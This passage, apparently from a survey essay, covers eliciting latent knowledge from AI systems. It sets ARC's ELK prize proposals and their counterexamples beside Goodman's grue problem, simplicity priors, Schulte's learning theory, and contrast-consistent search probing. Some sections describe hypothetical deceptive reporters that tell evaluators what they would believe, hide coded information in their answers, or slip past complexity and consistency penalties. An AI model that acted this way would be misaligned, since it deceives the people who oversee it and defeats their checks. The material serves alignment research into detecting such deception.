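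Norton's argument is somewhat encouraging, because T and B clearly do not describe the same facts. A thief who has the diamond can sell it, whatever the camera shows. So some facts break the symmetry, and the predictor, the part of the vault's AI that predicts what will happen, may represent some of them. Several proposals are attempts to use those representations without requiring anyone to know which answer is correct.

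### Rewarding reporters that respond to the diamond

The Alignment Research Center held a competition for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), its name for the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions worth $274,000 in total. *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by strategy and describes, for each strategy, a possible case in which it would fail.

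One strategy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since in the left column the direct translator's answers vary and the human simulator's do not. Developers could measure, for example, how hard the answers are to predict or how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes. They would not need to know in which cases the diamond is missing.

A reporter can, however, vary its answers without tracking the diamond. It could use the predictor's state as a *random seed*, a number from which a program generates arbitrary choices. For each picture, it would work out which situations a person would consider possible, pick one at random, weighted by how likely the person would think it, and answer as if that situation were real.

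Suppose that the picture shows a safe diamond in 1,000 cases, that the diamond is actually missing in 100 of them, and that people who saw the pictures would put the chance of a hidden theft at 10 percent. The reporters would compare as follows:

| Reporter | Answers "no" | Thefts it identifies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 times | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human simulator | never | 0 | 900 |
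| Random-seed reporter | about 100 times | about 10 | about 820 |

The random-seed reporter answers "no" as often as the direct translator, so a reward for variety would score them equally. It would also score the random-seed reporter above the more accurate human simulator. The labels would not expose the random-seed reporter, because people have no real doubt about the cases they can check, and it would pick the right situation in those cases. ARC had listed this counterexample before the competition, so the best proposals of this kind received only honorable mentions.

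Other entrants proposed rewarding useful answers. In the most common version, a second AI sees the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations. A direct translator's answers should help the second AI, because true statements about the vault reveal a lot about the predictor's state. Answers based on a random seed may be useless in practice, because working back from them to the activations could take too much computation.

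But a reporter could hide a code in its answers. It might convey information through small changes in wording, or answer questions that people cannot check by an arbitrary convention. Suppose there are ten such questions, and the true answer to each is independently "yes" nine times out of ten. Ten truthful answers then carry less than 5 bits of information on average, because they are mostly predictable, whereas a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often can carry 10. The reward could therefore favor the code over the truth.

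Developers could limit the reporter to short answers that must be consistent with one another. The reporter could then hide its code only in its choice of a whole imaginary situation that fits the picture. Computing such a choice may be too difficult, and ARC awarded prizes to proposals that could fail only in this way. ARC still considers the failure possible, because many details remain open when people suspect tampering, including whether any tampering took place.

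A proposal by Sam Marks uses the bottom row of the table instead. In its example, a robber puts up a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond in its place, and then steals the diamond. Each attempt is twice as fast as the last, and on the tenth the screen goes up unseen between two frames of the footage. The robbery itself barely changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Developers could penalize reporters whose answers change a lot between cases with similar predictor activations.

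The penalty assumes that similar activations represent similar situations. But the predictor might store its conclusions as something like sentences, where a change as small as adding "not" reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump more than the human simulator's, and the penalty would favor the wrong reporter. The world can also be discontinuous, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum decides where it ends up a few seconds later.

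Abram Demski proposed a method closer to an actual intervention. To ask what would have happened if the diamond had been missing, developers would look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is missing. They would then rerun the later steps of the predictor's calculation and ask the reporter other questions, such as whether the pedestal looks empty. People would judge whether the answers are consistent. If the reporter were a direct translator, the change should remove the diamond from the predictor's picture of the vault, and the other answers should follow from that.

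The method relies on the reporter to identify the part of the predictor that represents the diamond, and that identification is what is in doubt. A bad reporter could monitor an unrelated part of the calculation and behave like a human simulator as long as that part looked normal. If someone altered that part, the reporter would treat the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is missing", and answer as a person would under that supposition. Sending the message could require a smaller change than removing the diamond, so the search would select it, and the answers would all be consistent.

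These counterexamples are hypothetical constructions, not experimental results, and ARC does not claim that training would usually produce such elaborate reporters. The random-seed counterexample assumes that working out what a person would conclude is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's own calculations. If direct translation were easier, training might favor it without any reward for sensitivity.

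## Favoring the labeling that is simpler or cheaper to compute

People often choose the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and "all emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are green if examined before t and blue otherwise". If correct answers were also simpler to produce than the answers evaluators would believe, a preference for simplicity would favor T over B even where nobody can check. Whether this works depends on how we measure simplicity.

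### Simplicity as program length

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a measure based on computer programs. Consider all the programs that produce a hypothesis's predictions, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest one. The hypothesis then gets a prior weight (its weight before any evidence) of

2^(−K).

Each extra bit in a labeling's shortest program halves the labeling's weight. If T's shortest program is 20 bits shorter than B's, T is favored by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, before anyone sees a label.

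This measure heavily penalizes arbitrary exceptions. The obvious program for "correct, except on questions 917 and 950" is T's program plus a list of the two exceptions. There are 499,500 ways to choose two questions from 1,000, so the list takes about 19 bits and makes the labeling roughly 500,000 times less probable than T before any labels are checked. The labeling that follows T but copies the evaluators' 9 mistakes needs about 70 extra bits to list them, whereas B needs no list. If the labels contain those mistakes, this patched version of T is more probable than B only if T's program is more than 70 bits shorter than B's.

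It is much less clear whether T or B is simpler. Reversing either one's answers on the fooled set F gives the other, so

|K(T) − K(B)| ≤ K(F) + a small constant.

In the earlier example, F contains 30 of the 100 unchecked questions. Listing them takes about 85 bits, so the two labelings differ in length by at most about 85 bits. This allows odds of more than 10^25 to 1, but the bound is the same in both directions, so it does not show which labeling the odds would favor.

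### The choice of programming language

The value of K also depends on the language of the programs. In a language with built-in commands for green and blue, a program that always predicts green is short, while a program that always predicts grue also has to include the value of t and an instruction to switch colors. Suppose this takes 20 extra bits. In a language with built-in commands for grue and bleen, the green program needs the extra 20 bits instead. Someone who measures simplicity by program length therefore starts at a million to one in favor of whichever prediction uses a color built into their language.

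For any two general-purpose programming languages, a hypothesis's K differs between them by at most a constant c, which is the same for every hypothesis. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program that follows it. But c can easily be 20 bits, which is enough to reverse the preference in this example.

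The usual reply is that evidence eventually makes the constant irrelevant. Suppose one hypothesis makes each observed result twice as probable as its rival does. Someone whose language led her to start with odds of a million to one against that hypothesis will reach even odds after 20 observations. After 40, she will favor it by a million to one, and people who started with other languages will agree with her.

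A related guarantee limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a learner predicts yes or no by adding up the weights of the hypotheses that still fit the data and following the majority. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because every hypothesis that supported the wrong prediction is ruled out. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start (as long as no program is the beginning of another), so if a true hypothesis has weight 2^(−K), the learner makes at most K mistakes. In a different language the limit is at most K + c. If K is 500 and c is 20, using the other language raises the limit from 500 mistakes to at most 520.

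Both replies require evidence on which the rivals disagree. Each emerald examined before t multiplies the odds between green and grue by 1, so the million-to-one odds that came from the language do not change. A single emerald examined after t would decide between green and grue, but waiting does not help with the questions in F. If the learner receives the evaluators' beliefs as if they were correct answers, the guarantee even works in favor of B, because it limits how often the learner will disagree with the evaluators.

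A programming language with a basic command for "what these evaluators would believe" would be as artificial as one with a command for grue. But a predictor that already models people well provides something close to that command, and a reporter attached to the predictor could use it. So we cannot assume that T is short in the language that is convenient for a trained model.

### Scorzato's proposal

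Luigi Scorzato argues in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that dependence on language is fatal to program length as a guide in science. His example is a trick that makes any theory as short as possible. Move every term in the theory's equations to the left side, and let the symbol Ξ stand for everything on the left. The whole theory now reads

Ξ = 0.

No theory could be shorter, and the trick works for absurd theories as well as for good ones.

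Scorzato wants to exclude such reformulations without excluding legitimate ones. He requires every theory to list the quantities it takes to be directly measurable and the precision of each measurement. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and every measurement has the same outcome and precision in both. A theory's complexity is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation in any language.

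The measurement condition rules out some versions of a theory that logic allows. If a physicist replaces the standard unit of length with the length of her own foot, her equations stay the same but her measurements become less precise, so she has a different theory. Similarly, "Ξ = 0" is a legitimate version of a theory only if someone can measure Ξ directly and as precisely as the original quantities. Because a measurement of grue near t has a split range, a theory that uses grue has to define it from color and time, which makes the theory longer.

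He also applies the idea to the satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters have to assume that people rarely lie, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. They could hide the exception by calling everyone else "Ξ-people" and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie, which is as short as the ordinary assumption. But to use the term throughout history and science, they would need to know whether each participant in every survey and study had claimed to have lived in Bielefeld. Nobody has recorded this, so the new wording does not fit the existing data as precisely as the old one.

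Under the resulting theory of choice, scientists should drop a theory if a rival is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and clearly better in one of these respects. They should keep both if the difference in complexity is smaller than the uncertainty in estimating it.

This gives green an advantage over grue that does not depend on the words we use, which program length alone cannot do. But part of the original difficulty remains. Scorzato concedes that the line between direct and derived measurements is largely conventional. He also says that scientists estimate a theory's complexity from its existing formulation in ordinary scientific language, because radically reformulating a real theory is rarely practical. Those estimates therefore depend on inherited vocabulary, as entrenchment does.

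The proposal is also meant only to describe which theories scientists accept. It does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and Scorzato regards a demand to prove that they are as a return to Hume's problem. That is reasonable for a description of science, but someone deciding whether to trust a reporter wants to know whether its answers are true.

T and B are equally accurate on every checked question, so Scorzato's rule would favor one only if it were clearly simpler. The rule would eliminate the labeling with exceptions for questions 917 and 950, but probably keep both T and B.

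### Penalties on a reporter's complexity

In a neural network, developers can measure the cost of a reporter without choosing a language for all of science. The network's design determines how many parameters and how many steps of calculation a given reporter needs. Christiano and colleagues use this to look for a kind of training that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. Training would minimize

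loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, so the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total. Even a very small λ is enough to break the tie.

Developers could penalize the reporter's complexity, measured for example by the sum of the squares of its parameters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the vault, including how concepts relate to each other and how people draw conclusions. The direct translator only has to contain the meaning of each concept in the predictor's terms. Developers could increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need the meanings of only a few concepts, while the simulator might still need most of its model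 of human thinking.

However, the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as solid bodies, identifying the people is fairly easy. If it represents molecules, the translator needs a definition of which arrangements of molecules count as a person, and atoms or fields would require longer definitions still. The human simulator needs no such definitions because it applies a model of human reasoning to the predicted footage, and that model stays the same size when developers build a larger predictor. For a large enough predictor, the translator could therefore be more complex than the simulator.

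Christiano and colleagues work this out in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, where three simple rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbors. In their version, the predictor tracks individual cells, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. From these numbers they infer that there are objects, such as one kind that has five live cells and moves diagonally, and another that has three and moves back and forth.

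To report where an object is, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object and look for it in the grid. The human simulator stores only what people know about how objects behave, for example that an active region turns into a certain small, still object in 5 percent of steps. When objects are made of more cells, the translator's patterns grow in proportion, but the simulator's model grows more slowly because people still see the objects in the same coarse way.

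Suppose there are 100 kinds of object, each pattern takes one bit per cell to store, and the human model takes a million bits. If we treat the size of the human model as fixed, the costs are:

| Cells in each object | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

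The complexity penalty favors the translator when the objects are small and the simulator when they are very large. The translator's search also takes longer as the patterns grow, so a penalty on computation time counts more heavily against it.

The physical world has finite complexity, so the penalty on the translator could not grow forever, and Christiano and colleagues admit that their example with layers of physics is not realistic. They think other mismatches between human concepts and a model's concepts could have the same effect. A real predictor may also represent diamonds and people compactly, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. The definitions of these concepts would then stay short even in a large model, and the penalty could work.

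They also suggest a way to shorten the translator's definitions. A reporter could store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, instead of the exact arrangement of particles that makes up a diamond. Training would then search the predictor for whatever fits those facts. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, and they take up little space however large the predictor is. It is hard to set up the search so that it cannot return the human simulator, because the simulator's answers about diamonds also fit what people know about them.

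### Penalties on computing time

A penalty on computation time also seems to favor the direct translator, because it can look up the answer in calculations the predictor has already done. The human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question.

Looking things up may still be slow in a huge predictor. If it has 10^13 variables and an answer depends on a large share of them, even a trivial operation on each takes a long time. But the comparison is less one-sided for computation time than for complexity. A simulator that reasons as well as it can may also need more and more time, because drawing the best possible conclusions from evidence can be extremely hard. The translator can avoid that work by reusing the predictor's conclusions.

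This advantage matters only if the training questions are hard enough. If a simulator can quickly work out what people would conclude in every training case, the compute it needs stays fixed, and translation will again take more compute once the predictor is large enough. Adding impossible problems does not help, because they give neither reporter an advantage. For example, if the footage shows an encrypted message, neither reporter can decode it.

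Developers would need training questions that take a lot of reasoning to answer from the footage, but that people can eventually label with confidence. The predictor would also need to have already computed the answers in order to make its predictions. Suppose the diamond is in one of fifty identical boxes, which a machine rearranges thousands of times in view of the camera. People could find the right box by studying the recording for a week. A simulator would have to reproduce that week of work, whereas a translator could read the diamond's position from the predictor. The simulator could still find a shortcut, such as a fast method of tracking boxes that doesn't involve translating anything else. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training questions might work, and find this counterexample more hopeful than the ones before it.

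### Penalties on using the predictor's late results

The predictor computes what will happen in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. A direct translator should therefore be able to use the earlier variables that represent the diamond, so a reporter that relies on the final footage is suspect. Developers could let the reporter select which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and recompute everything else.

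Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a screen that rips later, and the predictor needs 100 steps to produce the footage. At step 60 it computes that the robber takes the diamond, and at step 90 that the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" after step 60. The human simulator can't answer until step 90, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

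But another reporter could be faster than either. It reads the predictor's variables in order and answers that the diamond is safe as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it has stayed. People's beliefs are always right on the training questions, so this shortcut never causes a mistake there, and it may sometimes save time.

The shortcut fails when a very competent robber first changes the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Suppose the predictor works out the tampering at step 30 and the robber's decision at step 60. At step 30, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can answer "safe" without using step 60, so a penalty on late results can favor it over a reporter that predicts whether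 the diamond will actually be safe.

### Penalties on working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would produce nonsense in a predictor with different variables. A human simulator only needs to find the footage, so it would give equally plausible answers with any other predictor that represents footage in the same way. A penalty on the number of predictors a reporter works with should therefore favor the translator.

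Nobody can count all possible predictors, so Christiano and colleagues estimate the number indirectly. A second round of training searches for the simplest predictor that would still let the reporter give answers people find plausible. If a much simpler predictor is enough, the reporter makes little use of what is special about the real one and receives a large penalty.

A dishonest reporter could avoid this penalty by storing a description of the real predictor. It would behave as a human simulator when attached to that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. It would then work with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score. The only addition it needs is the description, which may be short. For example, the Game of Life's three rules fit in a few lines, even though a predictor based on them can have an enormous number of cells to track.

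This kind of predictor defeats several penalties at once. It has so many parts that translation takes a lot of space and time, and its description is so short that a dishonest reporter can easily memorize it. A predictor that simulated the vault from basic physics might be similar, since every atom obeys the same laws.

Despite these counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues say that several of the penalties give the direct translator a meaningful advantage. They also consider penalizing inconsistent answers across different inputs, which might make the penalty on computation time more effective. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some training method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent. The counterexamples do show that a labeling can be simple or quick to compute without being true. Penalizing complexity or computation time selects the direct translator only if translation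 is in fact simpler or quicker in the model that developers have trained.

### Counting changes of mind

In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, the philosopher Oliver Schulte (2001) defends the preference for green by asking which way of forming hypotheses leads most efficiently to the truth. He does this without measuring the length of anything or how much computation it takes. His approach belongs to formal learning theory, and many of that field's results come from computer science, according to *Formal Learning Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

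An inquirer examines one emerald after another without end. She considers the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypotheses grue(1), grue(2), grue(3) and so on. According to grue(n), every emerald before the nth is green, and the nth and all later ones are blue. She knows that exactly one of these hypotheses is true. Schulte judges her method by three standards:

- It must be *reliable*, meaning that it eventually settles on the true hypothesis, whichever that is.
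- It must be fast, meaning that no other reliable method always settles at least as soon and sometimes sooner.
- Among reliable methods, it must have the lowest possible number of changes of mind in the worst case.

The natural method is to say that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears. An inquirer who follows it changes her mind at most once. If the 40th emerald is blue, for example, she switches to grue(40), which is then certain to be true.

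Suppose that after ten green emeralds she adopts grue(15). If the 15th emerald is green, that hypothesis is false. She could try grue(20) next, but she has to adopt "all emeralds are green" at some point, or she would never find the truth if they all are. If the 40th emerald then turns out to be blue, she has to switch again, which makes at least two changes of mind in the worst case. A method that postpones any conclusion can also limit the changes to one, but it is slower than it needs to be. Schulte reports a proof that only the natural method meets all three standards.

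The argument does not depend on vocabulary, because it uses only facts about which observations rule out which hypotheses, and these are the same in the language of grue and bleen. The hypotheses differ because a finite number of emeralds can establish grue(40) but no finite number can establish that all emeralds are green. Schulte uses the same reasoning to defend a version of Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary. A physicist who denies that a detectable particle exists until an experiment finds it will change her mind at most once. One who starts out believing in the particle may have to change her mind twice, giving up the belief after many failed experiments and returning to it when one succeeds.

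Unlike Solomonoff's, this defense is only that someone who starts with green can avoid an unnecessary detour, not that green is more probable than grue.

The result depends on the list of rivals. If the inquirer considers only green and a single grue hypothesis, as in Goodman's original example, the emerald examined at t may refute either one. Both choices risk exactly one change of mind, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either. The same is true for any finite list of grue hypotheses. Suppose the last one is grue(100) and she starts with it. She would switch once if she saw a blue emerald before the 100th or a green one at the 100th, and nothing could make her switch again after that. Starting with grue(100) is then as good as starting with green.

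### Chart's objection

David Chart showed in 2000 that a different list of rivals makes the method recommend grue. His list includes what he and Schulte call "gruegr" predicates, which apply to emeralds that are green up to some point, then blue for a while, then green forever.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the inquirer considers that all emeralds are green, that they are blue from t onward, and that they are blue from t until some later time s and green after that, where s could be any time after t. In each case she switches to the hypothesis that needs the fewest further changes:

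| What the emeralds turn out to be | Changes of mind if she starts with green | Changes of mind if she starts with grue |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 0 | 1 |
| Blue from t onward | 1 | 0 |
| Blue from t, green again from s | 2 | 1 |

Starting with green can lead to two changes of mind, while starting with grue leads to at most one. The same standards that favored green now favor grue, even though every emerald she has seen is green.

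Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepts that Chart's construction is correct and replies that it shows his method has no built-in bias toward green and blue. The method was meant for choosing a hypothesis from a given list, not for deciding which hypotheses belong on it. He used the hypotheses on his own list because they came from Goodman's writings, not because he thought they were better than others. He treats the question of which hypotheses to take seriously as a separate problem, and mentions simplicity, aesthetic appeal and historical context as possible answers.

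The reply is a fair defense of Schulte's method, but the method does not explain why people do not treat grue as a serious candidate, which is what Goodman wanted to know. Chart concluded that it does not solve Goodman's problem. Using it against grue requires an independent reason to exclude the gruegr hypotheses. The obvious reasons, such as that they are complicated or that nobody has ever used them, would also count against grue.

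### Cases that nobody examines

In his argument, Schulte also takes "all emeralds" to mean all the emeralds that someone eventually examines. He points out that if some are never examined, "all emeralds are green" could be false even though it fits every observation anyone will ever make. He suggests we could either assume that every emerald is eventually examined or not care about the ones that aren't.

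Neither option is available for the questions in F, which stay hidden in this sense and matter most. In Schulte's framework, the content of a hypothesis is the set of infinite sequences of observations on which it is correct. If the observations include only questions that evaluators answer correctly, "the reporter follows T" and "the reporter follows B" are correct on the same sequences, so they count as a single hypothesis. An inquirer could adopt either one and never have to change her mind, so counting changes of mind cannot favor T.

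The argument applies again if better evidence will eventually expose any wrong answer. The inquirer could then compare "the reporter is always correct" with "the reporter is correct until question n and wrong on some later question that fools people". By Schulte's reasoning, she should assume that the reporter is always correct until she catches a mistake, since this requires at most one change of mind. That may be good advice for a scientist, who loses little by correcting a theory, but it is poor advice for the owner of the diamond, because the thief may have sold it by the time she changes her mind.

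## Whether consistency requirements single out truth

A statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed using this fact in place of labels. They argued that truth obeys the laws of logic and that few other features in a language model are likely to. A probe trained only to give consistent answers might therefore find truth, and would then match T even on the questions in F, where the evaluators' labels are no help.

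### Contrast-consistent search

Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. Researchers take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two versions, x⁺ and x⁻, form a *contrast pair*. One is true and the other is false, but the method receives no information about which. The researchers run the language model on both versions and record its activations for each.

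The versions also differ in their last word, which is always "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A probe that labeled every "Yes" version true and every "No" version false would be perfectly consistent but useless. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. The average of a linear probe's score, θ · φ + b, is then exactly b in both groups, so the probe cannot score every "Yes" version above every "No" version.

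The probe turns these normalized activations into p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), the probabilities that the two versions are true. Training adjusts θ and b to reduce the average, over all the questions, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, the *confidence loss*. It is zero only if the probe gives one of the two versions a probability of zero. Here are some examples:

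| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), or 0.85 in the top row.

The last two rows have the same loss, so a probe that always picks the false version gets the same loss as one that always picks the true version. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe and kept the more accurate one. CCS could therefore never score below 50 percent, and choosing the reading used one bit of information from the answer key. They suggested a way to do without that bit but did not test it. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false.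 The false side is therefore the one where the probe puts the joint statement.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the datasets. On average, CCS answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers (adjusted so that each option came up half the time) and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The gain over the models' own answers varied a lot between models. CCS scored 71.5 percent on T5, compared with 58.8 percent for the model's own answers, but on RoBERTa it scored 62.1 percent, below the model's own 64.3 percent.

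They also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model seems to have represented the right answer while writing a wrong one. However, putting correct answers there had a similar effect, so the strange format may have caused the drop.

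These results were surprising at the time because it was not obvious that anyone could sort statements into true and false using unlabeled activations. But people can answer most of these questions correctly, so a probe for B would have scored about as well as a probe for T.

### Why every labeling passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favor truth over any other labeling. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, with the value 1 or 0 for each. Consider a probe that outputs

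p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

Substituting these into the loss gives

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is zero, its lowest possible value, and the probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. The proof places no restriction on h, so h could be T, B, or whether the question contains an even number of letters.

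The 1,000-question example has 2,000 statements, so there are 2^2000 ways to label them true or false. Requiring the two versions of each question to have opposite values leaves 2^1000, one for each possible labeling of the questions. The 900 checked answers then reduce the number to 2^100, as they did without the requirement. Negation relates only the two statements in a pair, so it doesn't connect the answer to one question with the answer to another.

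A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem, which covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any labeling, there is another probe that gives that labeling and has exactly the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the one wanted, the new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is still 0.01.

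The replacement would change the confidence loss in the table from 0.04 to 0.01, because this loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unmotivated quirk and correct it by also including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum. The corrected loss is 0.01 both before and after the replacement.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. As with convexity, a linear probe on a large model can express almost any labeling of 1,000 questions. But training will find some labelings more readily than others with equally low loss, and it could still find the true one. According to Farquhar and colleagues, which labeling it finds depends on factors such as the prompt wording, the training procedure and the model, and no principled argument shows that any of these favors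 truth.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

To see what such methods find, Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on three models: the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two smaller models, T5 and a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods that don't require logical consistency. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and *k-means* sorts data into clusters. The researchers applied both to the difference between the activations of x⁺ and x⁻, and ran each of the three methods 50 times from different random starting points.

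In one experiment, each prompt asked whether a movie review was positive or negative and ended with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". All the methods did well on Chinchilla without the extra word, but adding it lowered their accuracy on the reviews to 50 percent, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the questions by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 percent accuracy.

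Both versions of a question end in the same word, so a probe that tracked only the word would give them the same value. The probe must track a combination of the word and the answer. For example, it might classify a version as true if that version contains "positive" and ends in "Banana", or contains "negative" and ends in "Shed". This is the probe from the first theorem, with h as the random word. Its definition is similar to that of grue, but the search found it more readily than it found the sentiment of the review. The random word affected the instruction-trained model less, although some of that model's CCS probes still tracked the word.

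Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so another experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla, but not the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect with Chinchilla and T5. The instruction-trained model needed several mentions, and even then its CCS probes gave mixed results.

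Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not track Alice's opinion as such. Each prompt used "positive" or "negative" once to state her opinion and once to give the proposed answer. A probe that checks whether the two words match would give the same results on these prompts as one that tracks what Alice believes. This is a small version of Goodman's problem, because two descriptions of what the probe learned fit all the data but would predict different results for prompts that expressed her opinion in other words.

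The third experiment avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion on the text being classified. It used short texts with topics such as company, animal or film, and each prompt began with three examples of Alice naming a topic. In the modified version, she answered wrongly whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word. The probes then had to classify a new text whose topic she had not named. Half of the new texts were about companies.

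On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes followed Alice and got the companies wrong, while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means were much less affected and usually got the companies right too. The two smaller models did not show the effect. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the others that label-free methods in general confuse truth with opinion. It is more worrying for CCS, because the 50 probes differed only in their random starting points and there were no labels to show which had gone wrong.

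A defender of CCS could object that following Alice was not a mistake. In the experiment with the stated opinion, the completed prompt reads "I think it is positive" in a setting where everyone copies her, so the sentence may be true whenever it matches her view. In the company experiment, the completed prompt is about what Alice says, so it would be true if it gave her answer correctly. Both experiments therefore leave some doubt about which statement the probe was classifying. The objection does not apply to "Banana" and "Shed", because the random word is irrelevant on any reading of the prompt.

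Small changes in wording also affected the methods' results when there was no planted distraction. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths made the label-free methods more accurate. A probe that had found what the model represents as true should not depend on this instruction. Even if the instruction made the model work out the answer more carefully, someone without an answer key would not know which wording to trust.

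### What the consistency loss contributes

PCA does not require probabilities to add up to 1, yet its average accuracy in the original tests was 70.1 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed with each other more often than their accuracy alone would explain. This suggests that what CCS finds depends mostly on the contrast pairs and rather little on the consistency loss.

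Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by removing one part of the loss at a time. They trained each kind of probe from 30 starting points on the activations of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The average accuracies on three of their datasets were:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
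| Product reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Movie reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss does badly alone because the activations hardly vary along many directions, and any such direction satisfies it. Every probability is then close to 0.5, so every pair adds up to about 1. Schouten and Bloem changed the training to rule out the case where all the probabilities are exactly 0.5, but this did not help. They concluded that the confidence loss both prevents that failure and steers the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot.

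Suppose θ has a fixed length, and the two versions of every question score +1 and −1 along a truth direction but +2 and −2 along a belief direction. Both directions are perfectly consistent. The less likely version gets a probability of about 0.27 for truth and 0.12 for belief, so the confidence losses are about 0.07 and 0.01. Like the prototype rule, CCS would therefore favor whichever of the two had the larger effect on the activations, which is belief in this example.

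According to Schouten and Bloem, researchers want a direction along which the two versions nearly cancel out relative to how much the activations vary there. They found a way to compute such directions exactly, without random starting points, and to rank them by how well they meet this condition. Where CCS had worked reliably, the top-ranked direction was about as accurate as CCS. Where CCS had not, often no single direction stood out.

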